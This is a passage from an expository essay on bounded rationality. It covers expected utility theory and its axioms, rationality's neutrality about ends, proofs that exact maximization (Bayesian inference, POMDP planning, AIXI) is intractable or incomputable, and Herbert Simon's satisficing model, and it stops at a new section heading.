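# Bounded rationality, satisficing and bounded optimality as revisions of the rational-agent ideal

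## The rational-agent ideal and why it takes ends as given

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents (people, firms or machines that act) can choose well with limited information, time and computing power. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists work on it, and it began as a criticism of an older and simpler account of good choice. On the older account, a rational agent looks at every available option, works out how good the likely results of each would be by its own standards, and chooses the best. Economists call the imaginary person who always does this *homo economicus*, or economic man.

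A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given the information it has received, regardless of the time or computation needed to find that action. Its utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes or histories that defines what counts as success. Most criticism of this ideal concerns the calculation, which is beyond any real agent in all but simple problems. The ideal's neutrality about ends is easier to overlook. It sets a standard for how well an agent serves its ends, but includes no test of whether the agent should have different ones. Every revision of the ideal changes the calculation it requires, but it is harder to tell whether any revision also changes its treatment of ends.

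### Choosing by expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker's first preference is to stay dry with free hands, the second is to stay dry while carrying an umbrella, and the last is to get wet.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
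|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 4 |

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Leaving the umbrella gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it gives 5 whatever the weather, so this walker should take it. Suppose a second walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order but assigns them 8, 4 and 2. Taking the umbrella is then worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the second walker should leave it. A risky choice can therefore depend on how far apart the outcomes' utilities are, as well as on their order.

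Those distances come from the agent's attitude to gambles. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Utility in this sense measures preference. Jeremy Bentham had used the word to mean the surplus of pleasure over pain, but economists dropped that psychology because it forced them to invent exotic pleasures to explain ordinary acts, as the computer scientist Jon Doyle recounts in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992).

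### The axioms and the theorem

Why average utilities at all, when an agent could look only at the worst case, say? The usual answer goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944. They started from preferences between lotteries and asked what conditions on those preferences would make the agent an expected-utility maximizer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern added the full derivation as an appendix to the second edition. In modern presentations there are three conditions:

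- Ordering. Preferences are complete, so that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are also transitive: an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity. If B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B for certain.
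- Independence. If the agent likes A at least as much as B, then mixing each of them with the same chance of some third thing does not reverse the preference.

The representation theorem states that preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always favours the prospect with the higher value of

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where the x's are the possible outcomes and the p's their probabilities. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with scales of temperature. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a more ambitious theorem for cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. From preferences that satisfy his axioms one can recover both the agent's degrees of belief and the agent's utilities.

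These results show that an agent with orderly preferences behaves as a maximizer would, but they leave open whether anything in the agent's head corresponds to the numbers. The agent need not do any arithmetic, because the standard applies to the choice and not to the process behind it. Doyle points out that even a choice made by a fixed rule is rational whenever it happens to be the most preferred one.

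The axioms need a defence, and the best-known one for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. If she starts with A, she will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to swap C for A. She ends up with A again but less money, so she is worse off by her own standards. *Money-Pump Arguments* extends this reasoning to the other axioms and argues that agents who follow expected utility theory and look ahead avoid exploitation, even over an infinite series of offers.

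Independence is more disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a version of the paradox published by the French economist Maurice Allais in 1953. Offered $2,400 for certain, or a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain sum. Offered a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500, many of the same people take the chance of $2,500. No utilities for the three sums fit both choices, because the first requires 0.34u($2,400) to exceed 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and the second requires the reverse. People who choose this way often keep to their choices after seeing the algebra, and some philosophers think they are right to.

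### Three jobs for a theory of choice

How much the Allais choices count against expected utility theory depends on what the theory is for. A descriptive theory explains or predicts the decisions people make. A normative theory specifies the standard for evaluating a decision. A prescriptive theory recommends how a particular kind of agent ought to decide, given a standard and that agent's abilities.

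The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses arithmetic to explain the difference between normative, descriptive and prescriptive accounts. Peano's axioms define addition of whole numbers, so they set the normative standard. They do not describe how a child thinks when adding, and they would make poor teaching instructions. A good curriculum is prescriptive, and it differs for children and adults while the standard for a correct sum stays the same.

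Expected utility theory does not accurately describe the Allais choices or many others. It fails as a normative theory only if the people who made those choices were not making a mistake, and the number of people who chose that way cannot establish that. The distinction between describing behaviour and setting a standard for it also matters for revisions of the ideal. Advice to stop searching once an option is good enough might be a new standard of rationality, or it might be a prescription for agents who cannot meet the old one. Herbert Simon and the statistician I. J. Good both drew attention early to the time and effort that thinking takes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither gave up expected utility as the normative standard in his early writings.

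### Opposite ends, equal rationality

The axioms restrict how a person's preferences fit together, but not what the person wants. Suppose a ranger wants the wolf pack in her valley to survive and a farmer there wants it gone. They agree that the pack will survive with probability 0.8 if the valley stays open and 0.3 if the council fences it. The ranger assigns 1 to survival and 0 to extinction, so an open valley is worth 0.8 to her and a fenced one 0.3. The farmer assigns the reverse, so an open valley is worth 0.2 to him and a fenced one 0.7. She votes against the fence, he votes for it, and both are rational. If the farmer voted against the fence, he would be irrational, but only because his vote would not serve his aim.

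Any preferences that satisfy the axioms still satisfy them when every preference is reversed, so that the best outcome becomes the worst. The reversed preferences are complete and transitive, and they meet the conditions on gambles, because each axiom treats "better" and "worse" symmetrically. If the utility function u represents the original preferences, −u represents the reversed ones. The axioms alone therefore give no reason to prefer an end to its opposite. They do not favour selfish ends either, since someone who would die for his child can satisfy them as well as a miser can.

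The idea that rationality takes ends as given predates expected utility theory. In 1740, David Hume wrote that it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger (reprinted in Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, 2018). John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes two ways of following Hume. An extreme Humean holds that no preference is irrational and places no further limits on preferences. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but holds that some combinations are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Expected utility theory is usually read as an axiomatic form of moderate Humeanism.

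Many people find this too thin to count as rationality. In *Some Remarks About Rationality*, the philosopher Max Black criticizes Bertrand Russell's remark that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends." Black objects that, on this view, Hitler would count as eminently rational because he pursued monstrous ends efficiently. Black also imagines a traveller who buys tickets for two flights that leave at the same time for different places, where each ticket is the right means to one of his ends. Expected utility theory can handle the traveller, because a utility function ranks whole outcomes and no outcome has him on both planes, so he has wasted a fare by his own ranking. But nothing in the theory's axioms excludes Hitler's ends. A defender of the theory has to reply that "rational" and "good" are separate terms of praise, and that the charge against Hitler is that he was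 not good.

### How artificial intelligence adopted the ideal

For much of the early history of artificial intelligence, researchers took their standard of good thinking from logic, which requires consistent beliefs and sound inferences. Doyle argued that this standard was not enough because logic cannot rank one sound inference above another, so a reasoner with no other guide would draw endless true but worthless conclusions. Goals, as researchers normally programmed them, did not solve this problem, because a goal marks a result as wanted without indicating how much one would give up for it. Probabilities and utilities make these comparisons possible, and by the early 1990s a growing number of researchers had borrowed them from economics.

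When artificial intelligence borrowed the rational-agent ideal from economics, the source of utilities changed. Economists assume that people already have preferences and try to find out what they are, whereas an artificial agent's preferences, as Doyle notes, may be designed. Neutrality about ends is convenient for an engineer, who can build one method of maximizing and attach it to whatever utility function the job requires, but someone outside the agent now has to get that function right.

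### Three questions about ends

The question of whether a theory of rationality is neutral about ends can mean three things, and a theory can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

Broome has argued that a moderate Humean cannot be as permissive about ends as expected utility theory seems to be in the example of the wolves. He imagines Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences seem intransitive, but Maurice replies that staying home when he could have gone mountaineering is cowardly, and so is a different outcome from staying home when he could have gone to Rome. With four outcomes, his preferences form a consistent ranking. But if anyone may split outcomes like this at will, transitivity rules out nothing. Broome concludes that rationality must limit which differences an agent may care about, which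 is already a judgement on ends. Mamou answers that decision theory assumes a description of the problem that captures everything relevant to the agent, and has no bearing on whether that description is legitimate. This keeps the theory neutral about ends, but it also means that the axioms cannot show anyone to be irrational until the description has been settled by other means.

Black quotes a textbook picture of choice in which the decision maker has all the alternatives laid out and holds a utility function "at the outset". Nothing in the axioms refers to time, so the theorem does not require the agent to have her preferences before deliberation starts. The closest mathematical requirement is completeness, which is open to doubt. It is far from obvious that a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Many decision theorists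 follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the agent could fill the gaps in her preferences without contradiction. Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage himself thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside what he called a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* describes a small world as one in which it is always feasible to consider the consequences before acting, whereas in a large world some decisions cannot be made until they arise.

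The end an agent works towards can differ from the end by which it is judged. For economic man the two are the same, because his own preferences are the only measure of his success. For people they can differ, as when an observer calls someone irrational for wanting things the observer would never want. In machines the two are separate from the start. Doyle distinguishes an artificial agent's preferences from the utility the system has for its designer, its users and bystanders. The agent's preferences may differ from the designer's by mistake, because the implementation distorted what the designer meant, or because the agent changed its preferences with experience. They may also differ on purpose, as when one designer builds several agents to compete with each other.

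Three revisions of the ideal bear on these questions. In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed replacing economic man with an agent whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity it actually has. He later called this bounded rationality. Its best-known rule, satisficing, is to search until an option is good enough and then take it. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian set out bounded optimality, which counts an agent's program as rational if it scores at least as well in its task environment as any other program the same machine could run. The task environment is the environment together with the utility function that scores behaviour in it. In 2014 Richard Lewis, Andrew Howes and Satinder Singh developed computational rationality as a framework for psychology. It treats intelligence as the best use of limited computation in pursuit of expected utility.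 A closely related approach in psychology, resource rationality, explains mental strategies as the best trade-off between accuracy and the use of mental resources.

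## Proofs that perfect maximization is too hard to compute

To maximize expected utility, an agent needs the probabilities of the outcomes and a way to compare every available course of action. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella takes two lines of arithmetic. But computer scientists have proved that some ordinary kinds of problem almost certainly have no method that is always fast, and that the most ambitious versions of the ideal have no method at all. Many of these proofs concern worst cases, and a standard that nobody can meet may still be the right one, so the proofs don't necessarily show that the ideal has failed.

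### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps in a computation grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a doctor describes each patient by n yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has a fever. Each new fact doubles the number of possible descriptions, so n facts give 2ⁿ descriptions.

| Yes-or-no variables (n) | Joint states (2ⁿ) | Time to list them at a billion a second | For comparison, n³ |
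|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second | 1,000 |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days | 125,000 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years | 1,000,000 |

A computer a thousand times faster would handle only ten more variables in the same time. A method that needed n³ steps would handle 100 variables in a thousandth of a second. Computer scientists call a method polynomial if the number of steps it takes never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of n, and they use this as a rough test of whether a method is practical.

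The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains those where a "yes" comes with evidence that one can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every constraint in a given list. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but finding one may require trying a large share of the 2ⁿ possibilities.

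A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most experts believe that none exists, but nobody has proved this. PSPACE, which includes all of NP, is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, call a problem complete for a class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it. The PSPACE-complete problems are therefore the hardest in PSPACE.

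### Working out the probabilities

A Bayesian network is a compact way to store a large number of probabilities. It is a diagram in which each variable has arrows coming from its "parents", the variables it directly depends on. Each variable also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any joint state of the variables. If 100 yes-or-no variables have at most three parents each, 800 numbers are enough to determine the probabilities of all of the about 10³⁰ joint states. Inference means calculating the probability of some variables given the observed values of others, such as the probability of a disease given the symptoms.

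In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. It is this hard because a network can encode any satisfiability puzzle, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. A separate fair coin flip sets each of the puzzle's n variables. Each constraint has a node that is true exactly when the constraint holds, and a chain links these nodes to a final node that is true exactly when all of them are. The probability that the final node is true equals the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so it is above zero only if the puzzle has a solution.

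The difficulty applies to choosing as well as calculating. Suppose an agent is offered a ticket that pays one unit of utility if the final node is true, at a price of half of 1/2ⁿ. The agent should buy the ticket if the puzzle has a solution and refuse it otherwise, so an agent that always chose correctly would have to solve every such puzzle.

In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that estimating the probability is NP-hard too. The difficulty therefore remains even if a good estimate would be enough, as it might be for that ticket, where a wrong choice might cost next to nothing. According to the textbook chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, the result covers any guaranteed absolute error below 0.5 and any guarantee to be within a constant factor of the true value.

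A series of bets shows why even such crude estimates are hard. We tell the agent that the final node is true and ask it to bet on the value of the first variable. If its probability estimate is off by less than 0.5, it will never bet on an impossible value. We then add the value it chose to the evidence and repeat this for each remaining variable. After n bets, the agent has written out a solution if there is one, and we can check it quickly. A fast estimator would therefore solve every satisfiability puzzle. A mistake in these bets can also lose the agent the whole prize.

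Random guessing does not help either, unless randomness is more powerful than complexity theorists believe. In 1996 Dan Roth showed that estimating a probability to within a constant factor is as hard as counting a puzzle's solutions, which theorists believe is much harder than finding one. All these results apply to methods that must accept any network and any evidence.

### Planning with partial information

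Planning a sequence of actions can be hard to compute even when the agent knows the probabilities. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which each action moves the world from one state to another with known probabilities and earns a reward. If the agent can always see the current state, an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time. The problem becomes much harder when the agent gets only clues about the state, as a doctor does about an infection. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that this partially observed version is PSPACE-complete when the process runs for a limited number of steps.

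The difficulty comes from having to remember past observations. An agent that fully observes the current state can forget how it got there, but under partial observation the best action typically depends on the whole history of what the agent has seen, as Golowich and colleagues (2022) note in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*. With two possible observations per step, there are more than a billion possible histories after 30 steps, and each may require a different action.

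The 1987 result puts no limit on the size of the plan. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers plans with a short description, which are the only ones a real agent could store. Finding the best of these is complete for a class between NP and PSPACE, and even this more modest problem has no known fast method.

If plans can be arbitrarily long, the problem can become undecidable, which means that no program answers every case correctly, however long it runs. Madani and colleagues proved this in 1999 for an agent that gets no observations and wants to reach a goal with a given probability. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* explains the intuition: the world has finitely many states but infinitely many probability distributions over them, and the agent may have to search through infinitely many plans before it knows whether a good enough one exists.

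### An ideal agent that no computer can run

In those results, the agent has a correct model of its world. AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, starts without one. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives each a positive weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward under those weights. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can compute AIXI's choices.

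To prove by contradiction that AIXI is not computable, suppose a program could compute its actions. We could then write an environment that runs a copy of the program, gives no reward as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first does anything else. This environment is computable, so it has some fixed positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. AIXI receives only zeros there and learns to predict them, so its expected reward eventually falls below w. But the environment is consistent with every observation so far, so its weight is still at least w, and in it a different action would bring a reward of 1 at every step from then on. A maximizer should therefore expect at least w, which is a contradiction, so no such program exists.

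Leike and Hutter also asked how far AIXI is from being computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of answers that approach the right one, even if nobody can tell when they are close. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. The original version of AIXI, which has an infinite future, is not limit computable for at least some choices of the computer that defines its weights.

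One reason is that it is very hard to establish that two actions are exactly tied. The other is that the original definition of value counts rewards only in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter fixed both problems by counting all rewards and accepting any policy within a small margin ε of the best, and the resulting agent is limit computable. They also showed that a program can find a policy within ε of the best if the agent knows its environment, the environment is computable and never ends, and the discounting of future rewards is computable. So AIXI is incomputable mostly because its range of hypotheses is enormous. Maximizing to within a small margin is possible in principle when the range is narrower, although it may take far too long.

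### What the proofs leave open

Perfect maximization can be too hard to compute for different reasons. No machine, whatever its speed or memory, could compute AIXI's choices. A machine could calculate any probability in a finite Bayesian network, but for some large networks it would not finish in time. Chess is similar. Herbert Simon pointed out that a full analysis would cover more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Other calculations would finish in time but are not worth the effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Savage's example of working out a remote digit of π to settle a small bet. Complexity theory has little bearing on such calculations because it counts steps without weighing the effort against the value of a better choice.

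When the obstacle is time, there may be several ways around it, the simplest being that the agent never meets a hard case. If P and NP differ, an NP-hardness proof implies that every fast method fails on some instances, but not that those instances are common. The proof also concerns how the required time grows as problems get larger, so it does not settle whether a particular problem with 40 variables is manageable. Anyone who argues from these proofs that real agents cannot maximize needs evidence about the problems those agents actually meet, as does anyone who claims that they never meet hard cases.

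The problem also becomes tractable when the network has low treewidth, a measure of how far its diagram departs from a simple branching tree. The standard exact method takes time exponential in the treewidth but only proportional to the size of the network. With 100 yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 3, it needs at most 100 tables of 16 entries. Kwisthout and colleagues proved that, unless satisfiability is easier than most theorists believe, no method that accepts arbitrary networks runs in polynomial time on those of large treewidth. A narrower method might still exploit some other regularity.

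Approximation becomes feasible when the world is noisy enough. The hardness proofs need probabilities at or near 0 and 1, because the nodes that encode a puzzle have to behave like logical rules. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, found a fast randomized method for networks without such extremes. The method depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest probability that each value of a variable can have as the variable's parents vary. If an alarm sounds with probability 0.9 during a burglary and 0.01 otherwise, the ratio is 90. The method works if the largest ratio in the network grows no faster than a polynomial in the network's size. In a puzzle network the ratio is infinite. Even when the method works, its running time is polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so each extra decimal place of precision multiplies the running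 time (*Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, 2023).

Planning under partial observation also becomes easier when the problems are restricted. Golowich and colleagues found a method that computes near-best plans in quasipolynomial time, assuming that different beliefs about the hidden state lead to noticeably different observations. Quasipolynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. The assumption can be hard to check, because measuring how well a problem satisfies it is NP-hard in the worst case. In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) get a similar result from a weaker condition that can be checked in polynomial time.

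Each of these ways around the proofs depends on facts about the agent's surroundings or its model of them. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that no single efficient method can maximize in every possible world, but much weaker evidence that none can maximize, or nearly maximize, in a particular one.

### Can an impossible standard be the right one?

Even if an agent does face the hard cases, a defender of the ideal can reply that the ideal is a yardstick. Physicists begin with frictionless surfaces and still learn from those models how force, mass and acceleration are related. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* explains that some philosophers similarly first work out what an agent without limits would do, then judge real people by how close they come.

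The philosopher Christopher Cherniak gave a well-known example of how far away the ideal can be. Testing 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency with a truth table means checking 2¹⁴⁰ combinations of true and false, about 1.4 × 10⁴², which would take a supercomputer some 20 billion years. John Pollock made a similar calculation for plans. Someone who makes 300 two-way decisions in a week has 2³⁰⁰ possible plans, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe.

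Critics of the yardstick view appeal to the principle that "ought implies can". If a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground and Beth cannot lift it, it seems wrong to say that she ought to. In 1982, Paul Thagard applied this principle to reasoning, writing that principles of inference should not demand more than human psychology allows. On this view, nobody ought to maximize expected utility when doing so would take longer than the age of the universe, and a theory that implies otherwise is mistaken.

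Richard Feldman and Earl Conee replied in 1985 that some standards are beyond normal human limits. For instance, a mother may be psychologically unable to believe that her son is guilty, even if her evidence supports it. They also mention top grades that most students cannot reach and standards of artistic excellence that no normal person can meet. These last examples are less convincing. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a grade that no possible student could earn would be absurd, and it is unclear whether an argument about belief also applies to action.

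Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate demands from rankings. "Ought implies can" is plausible for demands, and Beth has not failed in any duty by leaving the truck where it is. It is much less plausible for rankings, because it would still be better if Abe were free. Expected utility can rank choices even when nobody can identify the best one. For example, we can tell which of two chess programs is stronger by having them play each other, without knowing the perfect move in any position.

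This defence has limits. Pollock argued that we cannot define optimality in a way that lets us expect optimal plans to exist. There may always be a better plan, which would leave no best one to measure against. The ideal may also be a sound way to rank choices but poor advice about how to think. Cherniak noted that people often have better things to do than keep their beliefs perfectly consistent, and that someone who spent her life checking them would serve her other aims badly.

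The case against impossible demands gives no reason to revise an agent's ends. The ranger who cannot calculate the wolf pack's chances still wants it to survive. But an agent's ends affect how hard the calculation is, because the rewards are part of the problem the agent has to solve. An agent indifferent between all outcomes, for example, maximizes its utility whatever it does, without any calculation. A theory that let agents avoid hard calculations by adopting easier ends would no longer take their ends as given.

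## Simon's model of satisficing

Herbert Simon wanted a theory of how an agent that cannot work out the best option might still choose sensibly. His interest began with a city budget in 1934 and 1935, when he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. Economics textbooks advised moving money between maintenance and play supervision until an extra dollar did equal good in each. Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that the heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's objectives but could not follow this advice, because nobody could measure what a dollar spent on either produced. One thought of a playground as green space in a grey city, and the other as a place where children could play with adult help.

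In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon turned observations of this kind into a formal model. A runner's top speed limits what she can do, just as a river across her path does. Simon likewise treated limits on thinking as fixed conditions of the problem, and his model describes how an agent could choose under them.

### The parts of a choice

Simon began with elements that his model shares with the classical theory. The walker deciding about an umbrella can illustrate them.

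| Element | Symbol | In the umbrella case |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives open to the agent | A | take the umbrella, leave it, call a taxi, stay in |
| Alternatives the agent considers | Å, a subset of A | take it or leave it |
| Possible outcomes | S | dry and free, dry and encumbered, wet |
| Outcomes that alternative a might lead to | Sₐ | for leaving it: dry and free, or wet |
| Payoff of each outcome s | V(s) | 10, 5 and 0 |
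| Probability of each outcome, given a | Pₐ(s) | for leaving it: 0.4 and 0.6 |

Maximizing expected utility uses both the payoffs and the probabilities. The more cautious max-min rule ignores the probabilities and picks the alternative whose worst outcome is least bad. Simon claimed that there was no evidence that people carry out these computations in situations of any complexity. He acknowledged that his own simplifications rested on everyday experience, and he left the question of when people use them to later studies.

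### Replacing the best with the good enough

The first simplification is to let the payoff take only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. The boundary between them is the aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology. With payoffs like these, the agent can choose in two stages:

1. Search for a set of outcomes S′ that are all satisfactory.
2. Search for an alternative whose possible outcomes all lie in S′.

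In a companion paper of 1956, Simon called settling for such an alternative "satisficing".

Suppose the walker will settle for staying dry. Taking the umbrella is satisfactory because it keeps her dry whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is not, because it might rain. She needs neither the probability of rain nor the numbers 10, 5 and 0. The second walker, who valued the outcomes at 8, 4 and 2, maximized expected utility by leaving the umbrella behind. If he also sets his aspiration level at staying dry, he should take it under the two-stage rule. The rule can therefore give a different answer from expected utility maximization even in a problem small enough to calculate, because it requires a guaranteed satisfactory outcome, however unlikely the bad outcome is. In an earlier draft for the RAND Corporation, Simon (1953) also listed looser rules, including one that does use probabilities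 and accepts any alternative whose expected payoff reaches a fixed level.

The two-stage rule may leave the agent with no satisfactory alternative or with more than one. If the walker insists on staying dry with free hands, neither alternative qualifies, and if she does not mind getting wet, both do. When more than one qualifies, Simon has the agent take the first satisfactory alternative it examines. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate plays it without checking whether another move also forces one. The choice then depends on the order in which the agent examines the alternatives, which Simon admitted he had no theory to predict.

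An obvious objection is that a house seller with an aspiration level of $15,000 would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon gave two replies. First, the seller may receive offers one at a time and have to answer each before seeing the next, so she never chooses between the two prices. Second, extra money above the threshold may matter so little to her that the two-valued payoff is a fair approximation to her real one. Neither reply covers a seller who holds both offers and cares about the difference. Philosophers disagree about whether she could reasonably take the lower one.

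### When a lower target makes the search easier

Simon compared satisficing and optimizing to finding feasible and optimal plans in linear programming, a method for planning under constraints such as a limited supply of steel or labour. A feasible plan meets the constraints, and an optimal plan is the feasible one with the highest payoff. If the planner requires only that the payoff exceed some amount, that requirement becomes another constraint, and she can stop at the first plan that meets them all.

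Settling for less does not always make a problem easy, however. If an agent could quickly tell whether any option reaches a given payoff, it could find the maximum by raising the target step by step until no option reached it. So where finding the maximum payoff is hard, testing some of the lower targets must be hard too. For example, an agent that counts only a complete solution to a satisfiability puzzle as good enough still has to solve the whole puzzle.

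Satisficing takes little search when satisfactory options are common. If one option in 50 is good enough and the agent examines them at random, it will look at about 50 on average, whether there are a thousand options or 10³⁰. If only one in a billion billion is good enough, the agent gains almost nothing by satisficing. Simon recognised this dependence, at least for chess, where he wrote that the amount of simplification depends on how many of the winning positions a player can recognise as clearly won.

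Simon also used chess to try to measure how much satisficing reduces computation. On the 20th move, White has in mind a set S′ of clearly won positions that could arise by about the 30th. White uses a rough idea of where each move leads to pick one that seems to reach a position in S′, then works through Black's replies. If a reply leads to an unexpected position that is also clearly won, White adds it to S′. If a reply leads to a position that is not clearly won, White may drop the move and try another. The player only needs to recognise when a position has changed from won to drawn or lost, and doesn't need a fine scale of values for every position.

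In a footnote, Simon estimated that sixteen moves in chess, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, which works out to roughly 32 choices per move. A computer listing a billion variations a second would need 32 million years to list them all. When Simon applied his procedure to two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

This experiment was very informal. It used two positions that Simon described in the RAND draft as "chess combinations", which are sequences where one side's threats leave the other few sensible replies. Such positions favour a narrow search. He did not give a comparable count for quiet positions or estimate how often the procedure misses a win. Later research on strong players gave the figure better support. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon reported that studies beginning with the Dutch psychologist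 Adriaan de Groot had found that expert players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before moving. Experts also remember many familiar patterns and what to do about them, so a good part of the saving comes from knowledge that beginners lack.

### Several ends without a common scale

The Milwaukee officials could not agree on how to trade off maintenance against supervision. Expected utility theory requires such a trade-off because it ranks all outcomes on one scale. In Simon's second simplification, the payoff is a vector with one number for each thing that matters. An outcome s is satisfactory if every number reaches its own threshold, that is, if Vᵢ(s) ≥ kᵢ for every i. The agent then searches in two stages as before.

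Suppose a job seeker requires a salary of at least $50,000, a commute of at most 40 minutes and at least three weeks' holiday. A job that pays $52,000, with a 35-minute commute and three weeks' holiday, passes. A job that pays $90,000, with a 45-minute commute and four weeks' holiday, fails, and no salary could make up for the extra five minutes. She never has to decide how much a minute of commuting is worth, which is hard, but the rule can reject a job she would gladly have taken if she had briefly considered the trade-off. The rule works best when the thresholds mark real needs or when she is willing to move them.

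Simon applied the same rule to groups, with one component for each member. Suppose the ranger, who wants the wolf pack to survive, will accept any plan that gives it at least a 0.5 chance of survival, and the farmer, who wants it gone, will accept any plan that gives it at most 0.6. An open valley gives 0.8 and a fence 0.3, so neither plan satisfies both people. A partial fence that gave the pack a 0.55 chance would satisfy both, and the council could adopt it without deciding how much the farmer's interests weigh against the ranger's.

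The third use of the vector is to handle uncertainty. If an act might have several consequences, the agent can treat the payoff of each as a separate component and give them all the same threshold, which is then a guaranteed minimum. In all three uses, the agent acts without the complete ordering of outcomes that the representation theorem requires. This departs further from the classical theory than a shortage of computing time would.

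### Aspiration levels that move

A threshold fixed in advance may be so high that no alternative meets it, or so low that almost every alternative does. Simon suggested the "vague principle" that an agent's aspiration level rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A job-seeker who receives three acceptable offers in a week begins to expect more, and one who receives none for six months begins to expect less. This adjustment tends to solve both problems, because a falling threshold eventually allows some alternative to qualify and a rising one reduces the number that do. In his Nobel lecture, Simon traced the idea to Kurt Lewin and other psychologists, who had observed in experiments that aspirations adjust to experience.

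An agent that finds nothing satisfactory can also look for new alternatives, which Simon describes as enlarging the considered subset Å. The council does this when it thinks of the partial fence. Simon noticed this habit when he gave students and friends a problem about running a hot-dog stand whose profit depended heavily on an unpredictable event. They were very reluctant to keep to the given options and tried to invent safer ones. He called an agent more persistent the more it widens its search before lowering its standard for what is satisfactory.

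Simon argued that an agent cannot, in general, work out how persistently to search for alternatives. If it could measure both its payoffs and the cost of finding alternatives, there would be an optimal degree of persistence, and agents that came closer to it could be called more rational. But an agent does not generally know these costs, and it has no weights for comparing the components of its payoff. It may not even know its own payoffs, since a person cannot tell, for example, how much they like cheese before eating any.

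### An organism that has to eat

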